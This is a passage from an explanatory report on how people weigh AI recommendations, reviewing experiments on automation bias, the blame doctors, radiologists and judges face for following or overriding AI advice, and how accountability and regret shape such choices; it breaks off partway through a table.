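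Participants seem to have taken the task seriously. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and had urged them not to kill innocent people by mistake. In the first experiment, people trusted a robot on a screen as much as one in the room, so the robot did not need a body to influence them.

But accuracy doesn't fully measure the harm. Random advice will persuade some people to kill and others not to, and both changes can lower accuracy. Yet someone who wrongly spares an enemy may get another chance to decide, while someone who wrongly kills a civilian will not. To learn whether the robot made people less willing to hold off, we would need to compare how often it persuaded them to kill with how often it persuaded them not to.

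Students in a simulation may also differ from the people who would make such decisions. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national security context, with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. A brief introduction to AI might therefore make some people less cautious, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

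Horowitz and Kahn also cite earlier research in which people became more wary of algorithms as the stakes rose. Marcoccia's paid participants fit that pattern. The people in the Merced simulations don't seem to, but no lives depended on their decisions, so the simulations can't show how wary they would have been in an actual emergency.

### Short of time, or under pressure to agree?

In an emergency, people are short of time and are also being told what to do, by a person or a machine. Shaw and Nave tested only the shortage of time. In their second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had as long as they liked. On puzzles without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who consulted the chatbot followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it, so the limit did not make them follow wrong answers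 more often. They also followed fewer correct answers with the limit (67.4% against 80.3%), perhaps in part because some ran out of time while using the chatbot.

Rastogi's workers did follow wrong predictions more often when they had less time, so the effect of a time limit probably depends on the task. A time limit can also rule out holding off even when no AI is involved. In the doctor's example, waiting was best at a risk of 40% when the delay did 0.4 units of harm. If the patient is deteriorating and the delay does 0.7 units of harm, acting now is better. If the delay does more than 0.8 units, waiting isn't best at any level of risk. A doctor who stops asking for tests in such a case may be responding to the emergency rather than to the recommendation.

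Unlike time pressure, pressure from others does not go away when people have more time to think. The virtual emergencies offer slight evidence of this social pressure. Students followed a humanoid robot 69% of the time and a robot without a human form 49% of the time. Both groups faced the same kinds of emergency, so a shortage of time cannot easily explain the difference. People may have felt more obliged to go along with something that looked like a person, or thought it more competent. The researchers suggest that extreme stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their urge to rely on companions, which becomes dangerous when the companion is a machine that makes mistakes.

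No other person was pressing the students to agree. In the intensive-care simulation by Festor and colleagues, a nurse pressed the physicians, but only two gave in. The others had their own prescriptions to defend, and the dose looked wrong to them. Those reasons may have mattered more than whether the pressure came from a robot or a colleague.

### Declining to answer and delaying an action

Saying "I don't know" about a turtle's colour does no harm and leaves nothing to settle later. Delaying an action leaves the decision open, and the value of the delay depends on what the person can learn and what else happens while they wait. A person in a burning building learns little by standing still while the smoke spreads. A drone operator who keeps watching may see that the figure is carrying a child.

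So a tendency to answer trivia questions too readily need not carry over to actions. A person might repeat an AI's guess about a film, where a mistake is embarrassing at worst, but refuse to perform an operation it recommends. Someone else may admit to having no idea whether the AI is right and follow it anyway because they have to do something.

Festor's physicians could say how they would treat the patient and also ask for help, which is closer to how people hold off at work. Unsafe advice made them more willing to ask for help. A strange dose apparently created a new conflict, whereas most people found nothing to disagree with in the AI's film answers. The physicians could also ask for help without any downside for themselves. On a real ward, the senior colleague may be asleep, and a junior doctor who calls may have to explain why the AI's answer wasn't good enough.

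## Are people blamed more for rejecting AI advice than for following it?

A junior doctor may expect trouble for doubting an AI's answer, and the legal scholar Harry Surden thinks judges face a similar pressure. Some American courts give judges a computer-generated score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Surden (2019) imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high score. If the defendant reoffends, critics can point to a precise-looking number on the record that the judge disregarded. A judge who follows the score can cite it as a justification. Surden therefore thinks judges have an incentive to follow the score whatever they think of the defendant. Some of the responsibility then shifts from the judge to the software, and from the court to the company that made it.

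Some doctors share this worry. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, they discussed what would happen if their assessment of a patient differed from an AI's, for example when software flags someone as a suicide risk. One asked how doctors would defend themselves in court if something went wrong. But another thought a psychiatrist who simply trusted the machine would also be at fault if the patient died.

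Surden argues that overriding the AI adds blame if things go wrong (a penalty) and that following it takes some blame away (a shield). Either effect would make following safer than overriding. But getting an AI system would leave people worse off if it brought only the penalty, and no worse off if it brought only the shield, even when they override. Testing the two claims separately requires a comparison with someone who made the same mistake without any AI.

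Real cases are still too rare to compare how much people are blamed for rejecting AI advice and for following it. Sánchez cites a 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Researchers have therefore asked people to judge invented cases.

### Two doses and two recommendations

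*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed American adults about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 milligrams. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose. The treatment harms the patient in all four versions. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

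The researchers mainly compared doctors who had received the same recommendation. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants gave the doctor an average of 5.77 for accepting and 3.87 for rejecting. When it recommended the unusual dose, the averages were 5.09 and 4.55. A doctor who rejects the standard dose both overrides the AI and departs from normal practice, so these comparisons mix two effects. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of following the AI.

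In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts usually rely on court-appointed medical experts, whereas an American jury has to choose between experts hired by each side. The article gives one average for the physicians as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. This report's table uses 6.07, which fits the article's other statistics.

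| Who judged | Dose given | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor overrode the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| | Unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 |
| | Unusual | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.76 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
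| | Unusual | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |

In 2020, following the AI added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended it. A doctor who rejected a standard recommendation therefore lost 1.90 points. A doctor who rejected an unusual one lost 1.22 but gained 0.68 for giving the standard dose, a net loss of 0.54.

Legal scholars had warned that doctors would take a risk if they departed from standard care on an AI's advice. But the participants Tobia and colleagues surveyed in 2020 gave the AI's recommendation nearly twice as much weight as normal practice. The researchers excluded about a third of the people who completed the survey, mostly for failing questions about the story, but including them did not change the conclusions.

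### A smaller effect three years later

Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to follow AI would grow as its use became more common. Among American adults, the incentive instead fell by about two-thirds between the two experiments, more than chance would plausibly produce. Doctors who followed the AI received similar ratings in both years. Most of the change came from doctors who overrode it. Their ratings rose by about half a point if they gave the standard dose and almost a full point if they gave the unusual one.

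Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as evidence that these judgements are stable over time. The effect did keep the same direction, but it was smaller than before. This doesn't prove that Americans became more forgiving of doctors who disagree with an AI, because the two teams recruited through different survey companies and worded the question slightly differently, and either difference could have affected the ratings.

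The German physicians' two differences, 0.24 and 0.76, are imprecise because only 248 physicians took part, but the average, 0.50, is statistically reliable (*p* = 0.01). There was no reliable sign that the physicians cared whether the dose was standard. The German adults showed the smallest effect, averaging about 0.2 points (*p* = 0.04).

If court-appointed experts think like these physicians, German doctors also have a reason to follow the AI. But the physicians worked at four university hospitals, and few may have assessed negligence cases. They were also lenient. They gave a lower rating to the doctor who overrode the AI to give an unusual dose, but it was still 5.31 out of 7.

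American courts might also protect some of the doctors whom participants rated poorly. A doctor who rejects an unusual recommendation has given standard care, and if nobody disputes that, a judge could end the case before it reaches a jury. Most other cases settle, but lawyers negotiate with a jury's likely verdict in mind.

All the doctors in these two experiments had an AI. The ratings therefore show that participants preferred following the AI to overriding it, but not whether overriding lowered a doctor's rating or following raised it.

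### When the AI sees what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues ran a 2025 experiment with 1,334 mock jurors that included a radiologist working without AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the experiment in detail. About half of the jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and the rest about one who had missed a cancer. The mistake in the cancer case delayed treatment and the patient died, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. Jurors then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who decided that the radiologist had not.

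| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI caught it, but is wrong about 50% of the scans it flags | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, disagreeing with a correct AI raised findings of fault by 16.6 percentage points compared with having no AI (*p* = 0.01). Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong lowered them by 6.3 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.33). The cancer case was similar, with a rise of 13.5 points for disagreeing and a fall of 1.7 for agreeing. The radiologists in Bernstein's study were therefore blamed more for rejecting correct AI advice but not clearly less for following wrong advice, so the AI would increase their legal risk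 unless it also prevented enough mistakes.

Telling jurors about the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in both cases, but more in the brain bleed case, where it reduced the gap between radiologists who disagreed with the AI and those who agreed from 22.9 points to 14.8. In the cancer case, the gap grew from 15.2 points to 16.7, because the information helped radiologists who agreed with the AI slightly more than those who disagreed.

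Bernstein suggests people tend to think of AI as magic, and feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% figure, which means half of the AI's alarms are false. It fits the 1% figure less well, because that figure makes the AI look very reliable when it clears a scan. Jurors may instead have thought that a bleed must have been hard to see if such a reliable system missed it.

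In an older experiment, Lowe et al. also found that reliability matters. They asked mock jurors about auditors who had used a computerised decision aid before an audit failed. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held auditors more responsible for overriding it than for not using one, and less responsible for relying on it. When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference to the auditors' liability.

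### Reading the scan first

The 2026 mock-jury experiment described earlier was a follow-up that reused this brain-bleed case. About 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault, close to the 72.9% in the 2025 experiment, but this fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's flag. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that 53% is close to the level without any AI. An initial reading therefore seems to have removed most or all of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, though the comparison with no AI involves two separate groups of jurors.

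In the double-read version, the radiologist formed an independent opinion and also looked at the scan twice, and either may have impressed jurors. Adding a version in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the AI's flag would help separate these explanations, because it would involve the same effort without the independence. The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* does not rule out either explanation.

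A second reading offers legal protection but takes time. However, in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird argues that radiologists who are afraid to contradict an AI pass costs on to patients through unnecessary scans and tests.

Even if people are blamed more for overriding an AI, doing so can be legally safer when they have good reason to think it is wrong. Tobia and colleagues note that a doctor's legal risk depends on both the chance of harm and the chance of being held liable if harm occurs. If jurors find fault in 73% of cases where overriding led to harm and 50% of cases where following did, and patients are equally likely to sue either way, overriding is legally safer when it makes harm at least a third less likely. A doctor who is almost certain that the AI has mixed up two patients therefore has legal as well as medical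 reasons to override it. The extra blame matters most when the doctor thinks the AI is only slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

### The judge and the drunk driver

Two experiments tested Surden's prediction in a courtroom scenario much like his and found little support for it. In the first, 2,765 American adults read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then caused another drunk-driving accident that killed a pedestrian. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised the judge, who had either followed a recommendation of probation or overridden a recommendation of prison.

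Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10. They blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale's range. For a judge who overrode it, the increase was about 6%. The small difference between following and overriding could be due to chance. Participants blamed the algorithm when it wrongly recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. The advice also did not affect how willing they were to vote for the judge.

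In the second experiment, another 1,423 adults again blamed judges slightly more if they had used the algorithm, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The two experiments suggest that using an algorithm does not protect a judge from blame, and that overriding it adds little or no blame. They also provide no evidence that algorithms have special authority, since the probation officer's advice had about the same effect.

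People may shift slightly less blame onto an AI adviser than onto a human one. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people divided responsibility between an adviser and someone who had followed the adviser's selfish advice. Higher scores meant more responsibility for the adviser, and the average was 37.8 for human advisers and 35.7 for AI advisers. When the decision-maker had rejected the advice, it made no difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

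However, averages can hide the reactions of the people Surden was worried about. The second courtroom experiment also measured how much participants trusted experts in general. Participants with the most trust assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least when the judge had overridden the algorithm, and about 17% less when the judge had followed it. Only a minority trusted experts enough to blame a judge who overrode the algorithm more than one who had decided alone. A judge whose critics came mainly from that minority could face the backlash Surden describes, even if the general public would not join in.

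### Why doctors and judges might fare differently

*Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006), an earlier medical experiment, found yet another pattern. Medical students and undergraduates considered a doctor less at fault for a bad outcome if the doctor had followed a computer's advice, but they considered a doctor who had defied the computer about as much at fault as one who had not used it. The table compares the experiments that included someone without a decision aid.

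| Who made the mistake | Blame for overriding, compared with no aid | Blame for following, compared with no aid |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor with a reliable aid (Lowe et al.) | More | Less |
| Doctor (Pezzo) | About the same | Less |
| Radiologist (Bernstein) | More | No clear difference |
| Judge | Slightly more or no clear difference | Slightly more or no clear difference |

Auditors, doctors and radiologists were blamed more for overriding AI advice than for following it, but judges were not. How much the medical and courtroom results differ depends on which medical experiment is used. In the 2020 cancer experiment, the doctor was rated worse for overriding than for following, by about 20% of the rating scale. In the 2023 replication, the difference was 7% for American doctors. The judge in the first courtroom experiment received about 3% less blame for overriding than for following, so the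 2023 medical result is closer to the judge's than to the 2020 one.

Part of the remaining difference may come from the questions participants were asked. The cancer experiments asked whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. If a hospital uses an AI routinely, participants can assume that most of its doctors follow it, so following it seems normal. The courtroom experiments asked how much the judge was to blame for a death. Someone could think that most judges would have followed the algorithm and still blame this one for the result. Bernstein's jurors answered a yes-or-no question about the duty of care, so a small change of opinion can change an undecided juror's verdict.

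People may also expect different things of doctors and judges. A patient wants the correct dose and may not care whether it came from the doctor or the software. Judges hold a public office that requires them to weigh a case themselves, as some participants in the courtroom experiments commented. In the second experiment, the researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm came from people's belief that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement. That estimate is shaky because the total effect was small and people gave their opinion on this after learning that the decision had ended in a death.

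The expectation of independent judgement may also apply to medicine, though less strongly, which would explain why jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag. Researchers at Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science found that people were more likely to blame a hospital and consider legal action when AI was involved in a patient's harm than when only a human physician was. The reaction was weaker when physicians seemed to be actively working with the AI. But auditors also have a professional duty to use their own judgement, and Lowe's jurors still blamed them less for relying on a good aid. To find out how much the profession matters, researchers would need an experiment that describes a doctor and a judge in the same way and asks the same question about both.

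### Blame with hindsight

In all of these cases, the person who overrode the AI had apparently rejected good advice, and the person who followed it had accepted bad advice. This was true of both doctors and judges, so it cannot explain why they were blamed differently, but it does make the penalty for overriding the AI harder to interpret. The radiologist who disagreed with the AI had also ignored a correct warning that could have saved the patient, and jurors might have been just as harsh if the warning had come from a nurse. Researchers could separate the effect of disagreeing with the AI from the effect of missing a chance to prevent harm by telling some participants that the patient would have suffered the same injury even if the doctor had followed the AI.

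Most justified overrides never come before a jury, because the patient is fine. But a doctor who follows good advice may get less credit for the outcome. In another experiment by Pezzo, 59 undergraduates read about a doctor whose diagnosis was either correct or incorrect. When the diagnosis was correct, they rated the doctor's decision less favourably if the doctor had used a decision aid. A doctor who cares about praise as well as blame therefore has some reason to decide without the computer.

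Disagreeing with AI can also damage a doctor's reputation before anyone knows who was right. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants consulted a simulated doctor and saw an AI chatbot's opinion. When the two disagreed, participants had less confidence in the doctor's recommendation and thought the doctor was lazier. This happened only among participants who found the simulated doctor humanlike, so it's unclear how far the result applies to real doctors. If it does apply, doctors can look lazy for overriding AI advice, even though judges can seem to neglect their duty by following it.

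McLaughlin and Spiess's model assumes that decision-makers face a larger penalty for a mistake when it goes against a recommendation. The medical experiments support that assumption for cases that end in harm, but the penalty varies with how reliable the AI is and whether the doctor first formed an independent view. The courtroom experiments give the assumption little support, but they tested only decisions to release a defendant. A judge who overrides a low score and sends someone to prison may never face blame, since that mistake stays hidden.

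### Nobody waited

No one in these invented cases held off. The cancer doctor gave one of two doses, and the judge chose between probation and prison. The radiologist who read the scan twice came closest, but gave a definite answer both times, and the patient still received the drug.

Suppose instead the judge had adjourned the hearing for a week to get another report, and the defendant had killed the pedestrian in the meantime. The judge would not have rejected the algorithm's advice, but critics could still point to the high score and ask why the defendant was free. Or suppose the radiologist had called a colleague about the AI's flag while a stroke patient without a bleed waited too long for treatment. Some jurors might consider the doctor careful and others indecisive. The verdicts on people who followed or overrode an AI are little help in predicting which view would prevail.

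## What changes when rejecting the advice or waiting will be questioned?

Jurors judge a doctor after a patient is harmed, but the doctor may think about their questions while choosing a dose. Accountability is the expectation of having to explain a decision to someone who can reward or punish you for it. It could lead people to check an AI's recommendation more carefully, because they will need good reasons for their decision. It could also lead them to follow a recommendation they doubt, because that is easier to explain.

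Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016) draw on this review in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, an article on schools, and explain that the effect depends on the kind of accountability, the setting and the task. They list four things that make people feel accountable: knowing that someone is watching, knowing that others can trace a decision to them, expecting to give reasons, and expecting consequences. A hospital that logs every rejected recommendation makes rejections traceable, even if nobody ever asks the doctor about one.

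### Knowing what the audience wants

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation, and were told either nothing about that person's politics or that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, and others afterwards.

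Trained scorers rated the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1, while someone torn between wanting to punish terrible crimes and fearing that an innocent person might be executed scored 3.

| Audience | Complexity of thoughts written before the opinion | Complexity of thoughts written after the opinion | Opinion of those who wrote their thoughts first (higher is more liberal) |
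|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Politics unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

Before giving an opinion, people had the most complex thoughts if they would have to justify it to an audience whose politics they didn't know. They could not guess which objections they would face, so they prepared for several. People who knew their audience's politics shifted their opinions towards the audience's instead. Once people had given an opinion, having to justify it made their thoughts simpler, apparently because they looked for reasons why they had been right.

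People shifted towards the audience's view only if they had written down their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues infer that these people had tried to see the issue from the audience's side, rather than just saying what it wanted to hear. Adjusting for the written thoughts made the shift smaller but did not remove it, so some people may have persuaded themselves and others may have been polite.

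Even with an unknown audience, average complexity rose by only half a point. Complex thoughts are also not always accurate, and the death penalty has no correct answer to check them against. If only one or two facts matter, considering ten others can make a judgement worse.

It also matters whether the audience judges how someone reached a decision (process accountability) or only how things turned out (outcome accountability). According to Gill and colleagues, behavioural research finds few benefits from judging outcomes. Doing so can cause stress and make people persist with a failing plan because they have already invested in it. However, most field studies of high-stakes school testing, a form of outcome accountability, find gains in at least some schools, grades or subjects. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of the psychological experiments, emphasises the benefits of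 judging the process but also notes blind spots in that research.

The distinction matters especially for someone who waits. Suppose a doctor waits for a second scan and the patient gets worse in the meantime. A supervisor who looks only at the outcome sees a delay and a sicker patient, while one who looks at the process can ask what the doctor knew at the time and whether the second scan was likely to help.

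### What a recommendation reveals about the audience

A doctor without an AI system often can't tell which diagnosis a supervisor would favour. If the hospital has bought such a system and its recommendation is in the patient's file, the doctor can make a good guess. The recommendation is evidence about the patient, but it also suggests which answer no one will question. In Tetlock's terms, an audience with unknown views has become one with known views, and the doctor has less reason to prepare for objections from every side.

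The doctor may guess wrong about what the supervisor wants. A supervisor who distrusts the software may be more suspicious of a doctor who follows it, and then accountability would encourage overriding. The supervisor may also have no view about the case and want only a careful answer. But the doctor responds to what they think the supervisor wants, and when a hospital pays for an AI system and never discusses its mistakes, doctors have fairly good reason to think they are expected to follow it.

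Experienced professionals also adapt to their audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) tested something closer to an AI recommendation. Participants imagined owning a house and estimated its value from photographs and the prices of similar houses. They then saw an estimate from either an algorithm or an estate agent and could revise their own. Some needed the value to decide whether to sell, while others had to report it in a business loan application. The researchers expected the second group to feel more pressure to justify the figure.

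When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, they gave the algorithm more weight if they had to report the value. Aghazadeh and colleagues had not specifically predicted this. They think people expect others to see an algorithm as objective. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate. But a loan applicant may also want a high valuation, so participants who had to report the value could have differed from those who did not for reasons unrelated to accountability.

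Some participants learned that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. This made them rely more on the estate agent in both tasks. It also increased reliance on the algorithm among people deciding whether to sell, but not among people who had to report the value. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the possibility of error. If so, accountability can make an algorithm more attractive when its errors aren't mentioned.

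Tetlock's participants defended opinions they had already given, so a radiologist who records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may defend it too. That would help when the radiologist is right and the AI is wrong, but it could make the radiologist slower to accept a correction when the AI is right.

### Does accountability reduce automation bias?

Automation bias should be easier to reduce if people could catch the machine's mistakes but don't look. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a flight-simulator experiment in which participants could check an automated aid against their gauges and map. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. On average, participants followed 3.9 of the six instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

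Participants guessed, on average, that the aid gave correct instructions 82% of the time. The actual figure was 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain their errors. They would have avoided all of these errors if they had checked each instruction against the gauges and trusted the gauges. Expecting to have to explain mistakes might have given them a reason to do so.

Members of the same research group tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found less of this bias among people who felt accountable. When Mosier and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable, their performance did not change significantly. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often.

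The experimenters did not assign the feeling of accountability, so the pilots who had it may have been more conscientious to begin with. Alternatively, professional pilots may already feel answerable for a flight, in which case an experimenter's instructions would add little. The first explanation implies that employers should hire conscientious people, and the second that accountability works but many professionals already have enough of it.

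*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?* reports a more favourable result. In that experiment, 52 students used an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if they were accountable. By contrast, BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring task in which emphasising that users were responsible for the final decision did not help.

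Telling people "you are responsible" may be too weak a form of accountability, because it makes the decision traceable without telling them that anyone will ask for their reasons. The tasks also differed. Participants in a flight simulator could find the correct answer on a gauge, and the experimenters plainly wanted correct answers, whereas a recruiter can't look up who will be a good employee. When people expect to be questioned about a recommendation they can't check, they may be able to do little except choose the answer that is easiest to defend.

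### Forecasts that nobody has to explain

In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch gave managers a direct incentive to ignore bad advice. They asked 143 managers in German-speaking countries to forecast next year's sales of walking aids. The managers saw five years of sales and a recommended forecast, which the instructions attributed to either a marketing expert or an AI. The researchers had calculated that forecast with a method unsuitable for growing sales, so it was poor in both cases.

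If a manager's forecast missed by more than 10%, the board would question the manager's competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters. Some managers would not have to write the justification if they left the recommendation unchanged, however wrong it was. The table shows how far managers moved from the recommendation and how wrong their forecasts were.

| Adviser | Justification waived for following? | Average adjustment | Average forecast error |
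|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | No | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human expert | Yes | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI | No | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 5.99% | 16.97% |

With the human expert, the waiver cut the managers' average adjustment by nearly half. They seem to have accepted a worse forecast to avoid explaining one of their own. With the AI, managers adjusted slightly more when following the advice would have excused them from explaining. The difference between the waiver's effects with the two advisers narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059), and only 23 managers had both a human adviser and a waiver, so the result needs to be replicated.

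Aschauer and colleagues argue that managers prefer a human scapegoat because they doubt that a superior would blame an AI. But the waiver was equally certain under both labels, so nobody had to persuade a superior to grant it. When they had the waiver, managers with the AI felt less responsible for the forecast but did not use it more. Perhaps they still expected the board to question their competence. Managers who felt comfortable with such systems adjusted the AI's forecast less (4.48%, against 6.85% for the others), but this difference is also uncertain (*p* = 0.071).

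The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that people use AI advice to avoid blame. Its results fit the courtroom experiments, in which following an algorithm did not protect a judge from blame. The managers also had to name a figure, so they could not ask for another year's data or a better forecast first.

### Offending the adviser

People may also follow advice to avoid insulting the person who gave it. A patient who refuses an operation may seem to accuse the surgeon of greed or incompetence. Psychologists use the term "insinuation anxiety" for the fear that rejecting advice will signal distrust of the adviser. This fear can lead people to follow advice just when they have begun to distrust it, because refusing would then reveal their distrust most clearly.

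A doctor who overrides the software every day could seem to be criticising the judgement of the head of department who chose it or the colleague who spent a year installing it, and either might be hurt. In that case the doctor's anxiety is about offending these colleagues rather than the software, and it should fade if they cannot see the decision or have said that they welcome disagreement.

Some people may feel awkward towards the machine itself when they reject its advice, particularly if it talks or looks like a person. The students in the virtual emergencies followed a humanoid robot more often than one without a human form, though this may be because they thought it more competent. Aschauer's managers showed no sign of this awkwardness. Without the waiver, they adjusted the human's forecast and the AI's by almost the same amount. However, they never met either adviser, so they had little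 reason to feel awkward.

### Regret and lost confidence

Some of the pressure comes from how people expect to feel if they turn out to be wrong. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm. The employee saw either that colleagues usually asked a senior analyst for help or that they usually used an AI tool, and then asked the analyst or used the tool. The client disliked the resulting report. Participants rated the employee's regret on a scale from 1 to 5.

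| What the employee did | Others usually ask an analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |
| Used the AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |

On average, going against the norm raised regret by 0.25 points and using AI raised it by 0.89. The table shows that the effect of going against the norm came almost entirely from employees who used AI when others asked an analyst. When everyone else used AI, employees regretted using it less, but those who asked an analyst felt hardly any additional regret.

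That is mildly reassuring for people who want to override an AI, but choosing an adviser differs from rejecting a recommendation. The employee who asked the analyst never learned what the AI would have recommended, whereas a doctor who wrongly overrides a recommendation knows which answer would have avoided the mistake. Kornowicz and colleagues also note that earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu, some of them about medical decisions, found that going against the norm had a much larger effect.

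Rejecting advice may also leave people less sure of themselves. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. After a short conversation, participants predicted how much money another player had given them and rated their confidence. The researchers then showed them an estimate labeled as AI that they had set above or below the participant's prediction. Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell further among people who rejected it.

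Some loss of confidence is reasonable when a possibly competent adviser disagrees. People who reject the advice still face the disagreement, which they would have partly settled by moving towards it. The experiment had no group without advice, so confidence might have fallen a little just because people had to rate it twice. If the effect is real, a doctor who overrides an AI would meet the supervisor feeling less certain than before the advice, even if the original diagnosis was right.

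Less confident people could also be more likely to wait, since they have more reason to seek information. Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment could not show this because participants had to give a final prediction.

### Looking bad for using AI

Accountability can also discourage people from following an AI's advice. A worker who accepts every recommendation may look lazy or replaceable. Kornowicz and colleagues cite studies in which patients trusted physicians less when they used computer-aided diagnosis than when they consulted colleagues or decided alone. Undergraduates in Pezzo's research also gave a doctor less credit for a correct decision made with a computer's help.

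These findings are compatible with the mock-jury experiments, because a doctor can both lose respect for consulting the AI and face more blame for rejecting its recommendation. Doctors might therefore prefer not to consult it, but they lose that choice if their hospital displays the recommendation automatically.

Wanting to look competent can discourage people both from following an AI's recommendation and from waiting. A doctor might confidently override the AI to seem independent of it, but saying "I don't know" or calling a senior colleague could look just as weak as copying it.

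### When waiting needs an explanation

The earlier example of a doctor deciding whether to act can show how these pressures combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acting needlessly causes a loss of 1 unit, missing a case causes a loss of 4, and waiting for a result that settles the question causes a loss of 0.50. After taking any recommendation into account as evidence, the doctor puts the patient's risk at 15%.

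As in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a mistake brings the doctor a larger loss if the decision went against the AI. After a recommendation to act, the loss from a missed case is 8 instead of 4, so the expected loss from not acting rises from 0.60 to 1.20. Having to explain a delay adds 0.40 to the loss from waiting.

| Situation | Act | Do not act | Wait | Cheapest for the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
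| No advice, no questions about waiting | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Wait |
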